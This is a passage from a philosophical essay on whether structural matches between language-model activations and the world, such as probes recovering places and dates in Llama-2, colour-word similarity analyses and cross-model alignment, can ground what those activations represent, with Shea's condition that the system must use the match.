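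Even if we grant Lewis this, natural relations are too easy to find when a structure is small. Assignments A and B both preserve ordinary relations. If Corley has the fewest inhabitants, followed by Ashby, Denby and Barton, then assignment C does too, because its relation is "has more inhabitants than". Newman also anticipated this, saying that a defender would need evidence that some structures have *no* relation of the favoured kind, and that our experience of familiar objects suggests the opposite. He must be right about four towns. With seventeen unrelated rankings, by altitude, rainfall, age and so on, there is a better than even chance that at least one matches a given order. Twelve towns, however, have 479,001,600 possible orders, so an accidental match with a natural ranking is very unlikely. The reply therefore has some force for a structure as large as the one in Llama-2, which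 has tens of thousands of places.

Naturalness can also select the wrong content. Ashby, Barton, Corley and Denby are in alphabetical order, so assignment A matches the alphabet as well as the road. Suppose the unit with the four activations belongs to a program that sorts files and has never had anything to do with roads. Position along a road is surely more natural than alphabetical order, which is a convention, so if naturalness decided between them, the sorting program would represent a road. The same bias would favour cities over words as the subject of a language model's states, whatever the model was doing.

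### Fixing the relation in advance

Another reply is to decide which relation among the vehicles counts before we look for a match. The abstract of *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) traces the problem to theories that leave the structure over the vehicles unconstrained. The distance between two points is an obvious candidate for activation vectors. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) dismisses Newman's objection by arguing that matches between a model's vectors and what they refer to are not trivial, because the measure of distance is fixed. He means cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors.

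Fixing the relation among the vehicles isn't enough by itself. Newman's proof starts with a fixed relation R among the vehicles and then constructs a relation S among the things represented. Shea also finds the problem on the side of the things represented, because philosophers who appeal to isomorphism usually don't specify the structure there. A match can fail only if we fix both relations, and then it usually does. With "is a higher activation than" on one side and "is further along the road than" on the other, only one of the 24 assignments works. With distances on both sides, none works exactly, because the activations are unevenly spaced. Shea's example of a match between two definite relations is the honeybee's dance, in which a ten-degree change in the angle of the dance corresponds to a ten-degree change in the direction of the nectar relative to the sun.

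Søgaard's position is better than his remark about cosine distance suggests, because he compares language models with spaces that have their own distances, such as the activation space of an image-recognition network. His two further replies to Newman are less convincing. He says that the structures in language models are homomorphisms at best, so they don't inherit the problems of isomorphisms. But every isomorphism is a homomorphism, so Newman's construction produces homomorphisms just as easily. He also says that a world model, by definition, has interpretable relations. But he explains interpretability in terms of conceptual dimensions that are recognisable, presumably to us, whereas grounded content is supposed to be independent of interpreters.

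Choosing the relation *in advance* also matters, because fitting a linear probe selects a relation to suit the coordinates. If the activation vectors for a set of place names are linearly independent, meaning that no vector is a weighted sum of the others, the equation AW = Y has an exact solution for *any* table of coordinates Y, including random ones. In a layer with 4,096 units, up to 4,096 names can meet this condition. Without the penalty on large weights, a probe could then place every town perfectly on an imaginary map, which is a linear version of Newman's theorem. This objection doesn't apply to Gurnee and Tegmark's result, because their probe also worked for places not used to fit it.

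Even if we fix both relations and compare distances, assignment B has the same correlation as assignment A, 0.91, because B reverses the road and leaves every distance unchanged. We can therefore work out from the comparison that Barton and Corley are in the middle, but not which end of the road is Ashby.

### Søgaard's argument from alignment

Søgaard's positive argument is the most developed attempt to ground reference in a structural match with states learned from text. It starts from the observation that separately trained networks often arrange corresponding items in similar ways, which he calls near-isomorphic. Researchers have found such similarities between language models for different languages and, to some extent, between language models and image-recognition networks.

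We can line up two arrangements if they are similar enough. Suppose the space of English word vectors were an exact but rotated copy of the German one. A small number of known translations would be enough to work out the rotation, which would then translate every other word. In practice, according to Søgaard, researchers have built bilingual dictionaries starting from the numbers 1 to 50 or a few dozen loanwords. They later found ways to do it with no known pairs. One method trains two networks against each other. The first learns to move vectors from one space into the other, and the second learns to distinguish the moved vectors from those already there. Training continues until the second network can no longer tell them apart.

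Søgaard thinks that the same procedure could connect words with things. He imagines a radio that receives a talk station and has a one-pixel camera. From the talk alone, it learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, and that "yellow" and "turquoise" occur in somewhat different ones. Its states for the colour words come to be arranged much like the colours in human perception. Although the broadcasts are never about what is in front of the camera, the radio can match each word to its colour if the arrangement of the words matches that of the colours the camera registers.

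He distinguishes strong reference, which would be to the world itself, from weak reference, which is to some representation of the world, such as the states of an image network or recordings of brain activity. He thinks this might achieve either, but claims evidence only for weak reference. Weak reference relates one set of vehicles to another, so it helps ground content only if the second set already has some. An image network's states may well have content, because photographs of lemons cause its lemon states, but then a causal link partly grounds that content.

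Søgaard also argues that if language models had learned only relations among words, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from them without supervision. People can, so he concludes that the models must have learned more. The first premise is doubtful. "Hund" may be related to "Katze" and "Knochen" in much the same way as "dog" is to "cat" and "bone", and a procedure for aligning the two vocabularies needs only those relations. Alignment with an image network is better evidence that the models learned more, because it matches words with images rather than with other words.

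Søgaard has also suggested that a model's space matches the way our minds organise things, that our minds match the world, and that the model therefore matches the world. This inference is valid if the matches are isomorphisms, but may not be if they are only near-isomorphisms. If distances in a model correlated at 0.7 with those in human judgements, and the human judgements correlated at 0.7 with the world, the correlation between the model and the world could be as low as 0.7² − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02. We would have to measure that correlation directly.

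### Twelve points on a circle

Suppose the match is perfect and both relations are fixed. Language models' states for the months lie roughly in a circle, perhaps because of how people write about dates. In an ideal version, twelve points are evenly spaced around a circle, and the distance between two points corresponds to the number of steps between two months, counted the shorter way around the year. These distances alone don't determine which point is January.

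We can turn the circle by any number of steps from 0 to 11 without changing any distances, which gives 12 perfect matches. We can also reflect it, so that the months run the other way round, and then turn it, which gives 12 more, for a total of 24. Requiring the distances to agree eliminates nearly all of the hundreds of millions of possible assignments, but it doesn't help us find January, because each of the 12 points is January in exactly two of the remaining matches. Adding the relation "is the month after" would rule out the reflections, if the model has a corresponding relation, but 12 matches would still be left.

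Søgaard recognises one form of the problem when he says that the radio can find its mapping unless the colour words lie at equal distances on a sphere. But any symmetry in the structure produces rival matches, as it does with the months, so the exception has to be wider.

An irregularity can break the symmetry. If Denby were 40 km along the road instead of 30 km, the distances in assignment A would match perfectly, while the correlation for assignment B would fall to about 0.71. For the months, we could make the gaps proportional to the number of days in each. A matching arrangement would then have to keep February's short gap in place, so the only alternative to the original would be the reflection that swaps the months on either side of it. January and March both have 31 days, but December has 31 and April has 30, so the reflection fails and only one match is left.

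The same irregularity has to occur on both sides, though. A model's circle of months might be uneven because "March" and "May" are also verbs, or because many texts connect December with Christmas, and neither kind of unevenness would correspond to the lengths of the months. When a match is only approximate, the best alignment may fit only slightly better than the next best, and noise could reverse their order.

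The symmetry argument is much weaker for cities. The world's coastlines and settlements are so irregular that no rotation or reflection comes close to mapping them onto themselves, so a good enough match would leave little doubt about which vector goes with which place. Geography is thus a better case for Søgaard than the calendar. But irregularity only settles how to pair the vectors with the members of a set we have already chosen. The dots on a schoolroom globe have the same arrangement as the cities, so they match the vectors equally well, and structure alone gives us no reason to pair a vector with Los Angeles rather than with the dot that marks it.

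### What an anchor brings with it

We can also break a symmetry with an anchor, a vehicle whose content comes from something other than structure. If we know that a particular point on the circle is January, only two of the 24 matches remain. One is correct, and the other exchanges February with December, March with November and so on, leaving July in place. A second anchor at any month except July rules out the incorrect match and so settles what all twelve points stand for. In three dimensions, if two arrangements of colours differ only by a rotation or reflection about a common centre, three anchors in independent directions are enough, however many colours there are. Structure therefore contributes a lot, since it allows a few contents from elsewhere to determine many more.

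When engineers align two vocabularies using known translations, they provide the anchors themselves, so this doesn't help explain what the states represent independently of us. In the radio example, the camera gives the machine its contact with colour. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, highlight this dependence by describing Søgaard's view as the claim that machines can learn reference with the help of sensors. They reject even that claim, because they think it overlooks the difference between language as people use it and the inert sequences of symbols on a hard drive. A text-bound model has no camera, so its anchors would have to come from the history of the words it learned from. Søgaard accepts something like this for part of the vocabulary. He thinks internal models naturally settle the reference of colour words, but that chains of communication are a more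 natural basis for proper names such as "Los Angeles".

An anchor therefore brings back the kind of link that structure was meant to replace. Newman came to a similar conclusion about Russell. He thought Russell could escape the objection by admitting that we directly know at least one relation, which Newman called causal proximity and which holds between events that happen near each other. But he warned that someone may then ask why we shouldn't know other things directly as well. The same question arises for the months. People have used all twelve names for centuries, so if history can connect the word "January" with January, it can presumably connect the other eleven words with their months, and the circle seems unnecessary.

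Shea makes a related criticism of Ruth Millikan's theory, which combines biological function with a requirement of isomorphism. He argues that once the functions have given each sign its content, some isomorphism between signs and contents is bound to exist, so requiring one adds nothing to the explanation. His discussion of the bees also suggests why structure might still matter. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees to the vertical, such a dance would have a content, because the rule that connects angles with directions covers it. Similarly, the name of a village might appear only a few times in a model's training text, but the position of its vector among those of better-known towns could represent where the village is. If history ties the vector to the village, that position could also misrepresent the village's location.

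The activity used as an anchor is directly caused by the word "January", never by the month itself. Two such anchors would settle which *name* goes with each point on the circle. Whether they also connect the points with the months depends on whether a word's history can determine what the model's internal states refer to, as well as what its text refers to.

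## Matches measured inside language models

We can usefully test whether activations match the world only if we specify the relation, for example by testing whether activation vectors for similar colours lie close together. Researchers mostly use two methods. Representational similarity analysis compares similarities among vectors with similarities among the things that the words name. Linear probing fits a formula that converts each vector into coordinates. Either method can produce a match that is due to chance or to information that the researchers supplied.

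### Comparing two tables of similarities

Similarity analysis comes from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare measurements with no units in common. It only checks whether the pairs of items that are most alike in one space are also most alike in the other, without aligning the two spaces.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied the method to colour words. For the colours, they used CIELAB, a coordinate system with axes for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. Distances in CIELAB correspond to how different two colours look to people. The language models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which learned from text by restoring missing words or spotting replaced ones. The main analysis had four steps:

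1. For each of 18 common colour words, average the CIELAB coordinates of the colour samples that people called by that name. The samples were 330 coloured chips, with 51 naming judgements for each.
2. Put each word into many sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and average the model's activation vectors for it.
3. Make one table of similarities between the colours and another between the vectors, each covering all 153 pairs of words.
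4. Calculate the rank correlation between the tables.

The rank correlation was Kendall's τ. Suppose that red is more similar to orange than to blue in CIELAB. If the vector for "red" is also more similar to the one for "orange" than to the one for "blue", the two tables agree on this comparison. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (all comparisons).

BERT's best layer reached a τ of 0.24, meaning that about 62% of the comparisons agreed. This is a modest match, and static embeddings do almost as well on the same words.

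A permutation test can show whether chance would explain such a result. The researcher shuffles the pairing between words and colours many times, recalculates τ each time, and counts how often a shuffled pairing scores at least as high as the real one. With too few items, even the best possible match can miss the usual 5% threshold. In the earlier example, there are only 24 ways to assign the activations to Ashby, Barton, Corley and Denby. When we compare distances, the correct assignment and its mirror image share the best score, so a random assignment matches it 8% of the time. Eighteen words, by contrast, have more than six quadrillion orderings. BERT's correlation was statistically significant, and when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, the correlations were not.

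Picking the best layer also makes a high score by chance more likely. This hardly matters for words in sentences, because BERT's average over all its layers was 0.19. When BERT received each colour word alone, however, its best layer reached a significant 0.16 while the average was 0.01, so the 0.16 may be due to chance.

The match that Abdou and colleagues found holds mostly for coarse groups of colours. In both tables, violet is close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and grey, but the order within such groups doesn't consistently match. The match improved with model size, from 0.08 in a very small version of BERT to 0.24 in the largest. It was worse for words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", which suggests that the arrangement depends on habits of writing as well as on the colours themselves.

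### How a probe can succeed by chance

A successful probe recovers coordinates, which is more than an order of similarities, but it also has more ways to succeed for the wrong reason. The researcher divides the items into a training set and a test set, fits the weights on the training set, and applies them unchanged to the test set. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is an item's true value, ŷᵢ is the probe's estimate and ȳ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, one that gives every item the average value scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

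A probe with enough weights can fit an imaginary map as well as a real one on its training items, so it has to be scored on a separate test set. Adding training items reduces this overfitting only gradually. If the targets are random, a probe with *p* weights and no penalty has an expected R² of *p*/(*n* − 1) on the *n* items used to fit it. With 4,096 weights and 5,000 items, the expected R² is 0.82, although the probe would be useless on new items.

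A test set gives less protection against memorisation when its words also occur in the training set, as they do when a probe labels every word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that memorises that "walk" is a verb. To measure how well a probe can do by memorising, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives each distinct word a random label, relabels the whole text to match, and trains another probe on the new labels. The network can't have encoded these labels, so any success on the control task comes from the probe. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe labels 95% of words correctly on the real task and 70% on the control task, its selectivity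 is 25 percentage points.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks can differ too much from the real task. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so memorisation is the best strategy. More generally, a control only rules out shortcuts that would also work on the control task.

In their other experiment on colours, Abdou and colleagues trained probes to convert vectors into CIELAB coordinates for the 330 chips. For the control task, they gave each chip the coordinates of another chip at random. BERT's selectivity, measured in explained variance, was as high as 0.76. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

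That conclusion doesn't follow here, because the experiment built each chip's vector from people's naming judgements. If 40 of a chip's 51 judgements were "green" and 11 were "turquoise", its vector was 40/51 of the vector for "green" plus 11/51 of the vector for "turquoise". The probe therefore only needs to learn one colour for each word and mix those colours in the same proportions. This could work even if the word vectors were random, because the naming judgements already contain a lot of information about the chips' colours. Shuffling the coordinates destroys that information too, so the control task can't detect the problem. The scores also varied little, from 0.70 for simple co-occurrence counts to 0.78 for ELECTRA. The similarity analysis doesn't have this flaw, so it provides better evidence even though its result looks weaker.

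### Places and dates in Llama-2

Each name in Gurnee and Tegmark's data has its own vector and its own place or date, so they didn't have to mix vectors. They took the vector for the last token of each name and fitted a separate probe at every layer. They used the places and dates to train only the probes, not Llama-2 itself. The probes' accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher in larger models.

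The table gives their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. The last two columns show the proximity error, which is the proportion of items that the probe places closer to a town's true position than it places the town itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, the probe was trained without any data from the block being tested, so it had to place French towns, for example, without any French examples.

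| Names | Number | R² on test items | Proximity error | Proximity error with a whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
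| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| News headlines, by date | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

The R² of 0.911 in the first row is too high to be explained by chance. A probe for this model has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, and fitting it to random coordinates for all 39,585 places would give an expected R² of only 0.21 on those same places. The map is still rough, with a typical error of about 30% of the standard deviation of the places' coordinates. Nonlinear probes raised the score only to 0.926, so a linear probe recovers nearly all the location information that the nonlinear probes do.

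Gurnee and Tegmark raise a more serious worry, that a probe could learn the geography from the researchers' coordinates while the model encodes only which country each place is in. Suppose Llama-2 has a separate direction in activation space for each country, and these directions have no geographical arrangement. A probe could still produce a good map of the world by giving the direction for France the latitude and longitude of central France, and doing the same for every other country.

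If that were all, a probe that had seen no French towns would have no useful value for the French direction and would do no better than chance, an error of 0.5. The actual error was 0.164, worse than the normal 0.071 but far better than chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to others but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial arrangement, but acknowledge that features for larger regions could produce the same result. For example, a direction for Western Europe would help the probe place France. Leaving out a block made much less difference for dates, perhaps because a missing century usually has other centuries on both sides, so the probe only has to fill the gap.

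A control for this shortcut would shuffle coordinates among the places within each country. A probe that used only country membership would do equally well on the shuffled map. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control on a different problem. Its probes predict whether copying a model's state from one point in a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Since states from earlier points succeed more often, a probe might use only the position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position controls for this, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

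For Llama-2, the US results partly fill the gap, because the probe reached 0.864 on places all in one country. State membership could still play the role there that country membership plays for the world. The evidence within New York City is weak, because the probe's error was 0.433, close to guessing, when the training set left out a borough.

Gurnee and Tegmark also reduced the activation vectors to a few principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, before probing them. With so few components, the probe recovered the rank order of places and dates much better than their exact values. They infer that spatial and temporal structure accounts for a good deal of the variation in the vectors, but that the probe needs many more weights to convert the model's arrangement into degrees and years. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude made little difference to the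 probe's accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably reduced it.

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for chronological and geographical order without a probe, using commercial models that convert a whole text into one vector. They chose pairs of early and late texts, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and added the differences into a single direction. They then ranked the texts by how closely their vectors pointed in that direction. As a control, they chose the paired texts at random, regardless of date. They report that the method recovers meaningful chronological and geographical order, including for US presidents' State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019. The method fits no weights, so it leaves little room for memorisation. However, texts from the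 same period share topics, so a direction that follows changing topics would also order them by date.

### Comparing one model with another

The same methods can compare two models, and some researchers see agreement between models as evidence that both have captured the world's structure. In the best-known version of this idea, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They compare images and texts to the shadows that prisoners see instead of real things in Plato's allegory of the cave, and suggest that large networks increasingly recover the reality behind them.

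Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures whose vectors were nearest in a vision model. They did the same for its caption in a language model, and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is good or poor agreement.

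Later researchers repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours for each. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours (10/1,023). A score of 0.16 is well above that, but it still means more than eight in ten neighbours differ.

Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof about an idealised world. In this world, each event produces exactly one image and exactly one text, with no information lost. Certain networks learn vectors by distinguishing observations that occur close together in time from those that don't. For two observations *a* and *b*, training brings the inner product of their vectors, a measure of similarity, close to

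log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

plus a constant. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is high when *a* and *b* occur together more often than they would by chance. Since images and texts correspond one to one with events, two images occur together exactly as often as the matching texts do. A network that sees only images and one that reads only texts therefore end up with the same similarities.

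Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues say that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the amount of information that pictures and text share to limit agreement, and they found that more detailed captions improved it. But even in the idealised world, the proof is about how often things occur together, so it doesn't show that the networks would capture other relations, such as distance or cause.

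In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) used a more demanding test. For each of several thousand concepts, they averaged a vision model's vectors for its pictures and, separately, a language model's vectors for its name. They used 70% of the concepts to find the rotation, with reflections allowed, that best mapped the picture vectors onto the name vectors. Unlike a linear probe, this kind of mapping can't stretch or squash a space, so it preserves all distances within it. They then rotated the picture vectors for the remaining concepts and looked for the nearest words among 79,059 candidates.

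In the best pairing of models, the correct name was among the nearest 100 words for 64% of concepts and was the nearest word for about one in 20. Random choice would put the correct name in the top 100 for 0.15% of concepts. This fell to 0.11% when Li and colleagues shuffled which vector belonged to which word, and matching on word length and frequency alone reached 0.6%. These results are much stronger evidence than a raw similarity score, because the rotation was fitted without the concepts in the test.

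Li and colleagues explain the match by saying that "The only common source of bias is the world", but people's interests are another common source, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about. Some of the study's vision models had also learned from pictures with human labels, which bring in categories from language. Models trained on pictures without labels avoid this problem and still did well, with roughly 55% in the top 100. The language space also contains structure that no photograph could explain. The nearest words to pictures of a royal palm included "palm tree" and "coconut palm", but also "palazzo", "palatinate" and "palmtop", which look related to palms only in spelling.

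Li and colleagues use their result to challenge a second thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a system receives text and photographs with nothing to connect them. They think the argument fails if the two spaces can be aligned with little or no supervision. Their rotation needed known pairs, though as few as 297 were enough to beat chance clearly. Every method they tried without known pairs failed, although some succeeded when they started from a slightly altered version of the correct rotation. The match therefore exists, but current methods need known pairs or a nearly correct starting rotation to find it, and Bender and Koller's system has neither.

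### Correcting for width and depth

Raw similarity scores can make large models look more alike than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons, one of which is width, the number of units in a layer. A common measure called linear CKA compares the similarities between items in one model with those in another and gives a score from 0 to 1. If two models each produce *d* purely random numbers for each of *n* items, their expected score is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*) rather than 0. With 1,024 items, two such models would score about 0.5 with 1,024 units each and about 0.8 with 4,096. Real activations are less varied than random numbers, so the effect is smaller in practice, but greater width still inflates the score.

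The other reason is that deeper models produce more scores to choose from. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 30-layer models produce 900 scores, and the best of these is likely to be higher than the best of the 100 from two 10-layer models, even if none reflects a real similarity.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems with a permutation test. They shuffle which caption goes with which picture, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and record the best score over all pairs of layers. After hundreds of shuffles, they take the score *c* that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. If the real best score is *s* and the maximum possible is 1, the calibrated score is

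(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

or 0 if *s* is below *c*. A raw score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.10.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability, which looks like convergence. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. Other measures that use the whole arrangement behaved similarly, but the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, even over short ranges, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Li and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since finding a name among the nearest 100 words requires roughly the right neighbourhood but not exact distances.

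You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores distances, whereas linear CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. To separate the two changes, they introduced a global measure that ignores distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links connecting all 1,024 items, and counted the links shared by the trees of each pair of models. After calibration, the overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size.

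They then made each shared link count for less the more its length differed between the models. If, after rescaling, a link is *r* times as long in one model as in the other, it counts for exp(−|log *r*|/*t*), where a smaller *t* is stricter. At *t* = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model counts for half. The local and global scores kept 86% and 83% of their original values at *t* = 1, and 39% and 35% at *t* = 0.1. A stricter standard is bound to lower the scores, but the tendency for larger models to agree better also weakened, which is more informative.

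The spanning tree is partly a local measure, because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may be why the global scores correlated with the local ones at 0.968. You et al. show that the difference between grouping and distance matters more than the one between local and global. Models match each other much more closely in which items they group together than in how far apart they place them, much as the activations for the four towns preserved order but not spacing. If this match supports any claim about content, the claim should be about which items belong together.

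### What agreement between models leaves open

Landau and Keren, in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even perfect agreement between models would not show what they represent. They start from the problem of the frog's flies and bees, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised against causal theories. In their version, dogs cause a brain state, but so does the light that dogs reflect, and in poor light a horse may cause it too. Comparing two models can't determine which of these the state represents, because the measures only relate one set of vehicles to another. If two networks both confuse horses with dogs in poor light, the shared confusion increases their agreement. Similarly, if two language models place the same town three hundred miles from its true location, the shared mistake counts towards their similarity.

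Landau and Keren borrow a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact physical copy of a person. The copy's brain states match the original's perfectly, but on theories that base content on evolutionary history, only the original's states have content. On these theories, a perfect match doesn't even show that both systems represent something. On Shea's theory, which Landau and Keren find more useful for AI, the copy could acquire content by learning from its successes and failures, but this too depends on what the system does rather than how closely it resembles another.

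Landau and Keren also think that Gröger and colleagues' findings turn this philosophical problem into a practical one, since larger models have more opportunities for accidental correlation. But these are separate problems. Even after calibration removes accidental matches, it doesn't determine whether a remaining match is with dogs or with dog-shaped patterns of light.

A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that the best explanation of agreement between a vision model and a language model is that the world shaped both. Landau and Keren's argument is compatible with that explanation, but they deny that a common cause determines content. The grain in two planks from the same tree may match because of the same wet summers, but that doesn't mean either plank represents the weather. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that models align across text and images,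 but finds the Platonic explanation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence in terms of a probability distribution over events. The 2026 paper objects that such a distribution is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

Landau and Keren recommend studying particular tasks instead of comparing activations in the abstract. Researchers would identify which states carry content, trace what later parts of the network do with them, and explain how those states contribute to success and failure at the task. Vectors for palms in a vision model and a language model might have the same neighbours even if one is about trees and the other is about the word "palm". To tell these apart, we would have to look at how each network uses its vector.

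## Use as the condition that a match must meet

Suppose a van contains the unit whose four activations match the order of Ashby, Barton, Corley and Denby, but the unit isn't connected to anything. The match is as good as before, but it doesn't affect where the van goes. This is why most structural theorists require that a system use the match as well as contain it. Explaining the difference between using a match and merely containing one takes some care.

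Shea has worked out this condition in the most detail. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), he argued that matches are too easy to find only if we count those that no system exploits. He made this argument part of a general theory of content in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018).

### What it takes to use a match

As before, let R be a relation among the vehicles and S a relation among the things. On this account, a structural correspondence between them grounds content under three conditions:

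- Later processing in the system is systematically sensitive to R.
- S and the things it relates matter to the system's task functions.
- The correspondence helps to explain how the system performs those functions, and not just because some further correspondence is doing the work.

When all three hold, the fact that R holds between two vehicles represents that S holds between the corresponding things.

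A task function is an outcome that a system is supposed to produce, such as reaching food. Rupert (2021), in a commentary on the book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, lists three processes that can give a system such a function: evolution, individual learning, and the outcome's contribution to keeping the system going. A designer can also assign one. The system must produce the outcome in varied circumstances, as a rat does when it reaches the same food from several starting points. Identifying which outcomes are task functions for a language model is a separate problem.

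Place cells satisfy these conditions if the models of route planning are correct. R is the tendency of one cell to activate another, S is the nearness of two places, and the match between R and S explains how the rat finds a short route. The physical positions of the cells do not explain this, because planning depends on which cells activate which, and cells for neighbouring places need not be neighbours in the hippocampus.

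A process that reacts to each vehicle separately is not sensitive to a relation among them. Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. We can rank the calls by how high off the ground each predator usually is, which gives a perfect structural correspondence between the calls and the predators. But a monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the leopard call. Its response depends on the correlation between that call and eagles, so the ranking doesn't represent anything.

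Comparing two vehicles isn't always enough for structural representation either. When we look at something close, our eyes turn inwards. Suppose that one firing rate in the brain represents the direction of the left eye and another the direction of the right eye, and that the brain uses the difference between the rates to judge how far away the object is. Shea's definition of structural representation would require the difference to represent a relation between the two directions, but it represents the distance to the object.

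Gallistel's work partly inspired the account. In a reply to him, Shea reports that Gallistel thinks the brain computes with relations among its representations of places, but not with relations among its representations of colours. If he is right, brain states could closely match the similarities among colours without structurally representing those similarities. Abdou and colleagues found a match between BERT's vectors and colours, but their measurements don't show whether BERT computes with the relations among those vectors.

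### Neuron colours and asteroids

Williams applies the account to language models using two tests. A match passes the causal sensitivity test if later processing responds to the relation among the vehicles. It passes the success relevance test if the system does better at its task the closer the correspondence is. Examples show that a match can fail either test while doing well on the other.

Williams illustrates causal sensitivity with an example from Shea's 2014 paper. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and under some mapping their colours mirror a relation among things in a person's surroundings. The colours don't represent that relation, because no process in the brain takes the difference in colour between two neurons as its input. They wouldn't represent it even if it were something as useful as the distances to nearby food.

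In the other example, processing in a frog's brain does respond to distances between patterns of neural activity, and by chance these distances mirror the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. If the asteroids drifted, the match would get worse, but the frog would catch just as many flies. The asteroids are irrelevant to anything the frog needs to do, so the match with them can't explain the frog's success.

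*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields think about representation, draws finer distinctions between whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. Information about the texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat looking for food, but it could help a rat looking for somewhere to climb out. The signals that leave the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before that information is in a usable format.

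Many researchers regard information as more usable if a linear probe can extract it. By this standard, Gurnee and Tegmark's probe showed that Llama-2 has information about places in a usable format, but not that the information is useful for the model's task. Baker and colleagues accept that looser notions of representation, which don't require actual use, suit some projects. But a theory that grounds content in exploitation has to require actual use, not just a usable format.

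### How many of the 24 assignments survive

Now suppose someone connects the unit in the van. Pressing a town's button produces that town's activation, and a circuit compares this with the activation for the town where the van is. If the destination's activation is higher, the van drives forward along the road, and if it is lower, the van drives back. The van's task is to set off in the right direction, and it does so on all 12 possible journeys, three from each of the four towns.

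The van's circuit and task together eliminate 23 of the 24 ways of assigning the activations to the towns. The circuit is sensitive to which of two activations is higher, so the relation that counts among the activations is "is a higher activation than". This requirement alone eliminates none of the 24, because for any assignment there is some relation among the towns that mirrors the order of the activations. The task determines that the relation that counts among the towns is "is further along the road than". This alone eliminates none either, because Newman's construction also works in reverse. For any assignment, we can define a relation among the activations that mirrors the order of the towns. Only one assignment matches the two required relations with each other.

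| What we hold fixed | Assignments that survive |
|---|---|
| "Higher than" among activations | 24 |
| "Further along than" among towns | 24 |
| Both of these | 1 |
| "Lies between" among both activations and towns | 2 |

The last row is for a different van, which has to work out whether one town lies between two others. The correct assignment and its mirror image both preserve betweenness, so the van's use of this relation doesn't determine which assignment is correct, but the buttons do, because pressing the one for Ashby produces 0.1 and not 0.9. On Shea's theory, a place cell's correlation with a location similarly determines which location the cell is paired with.

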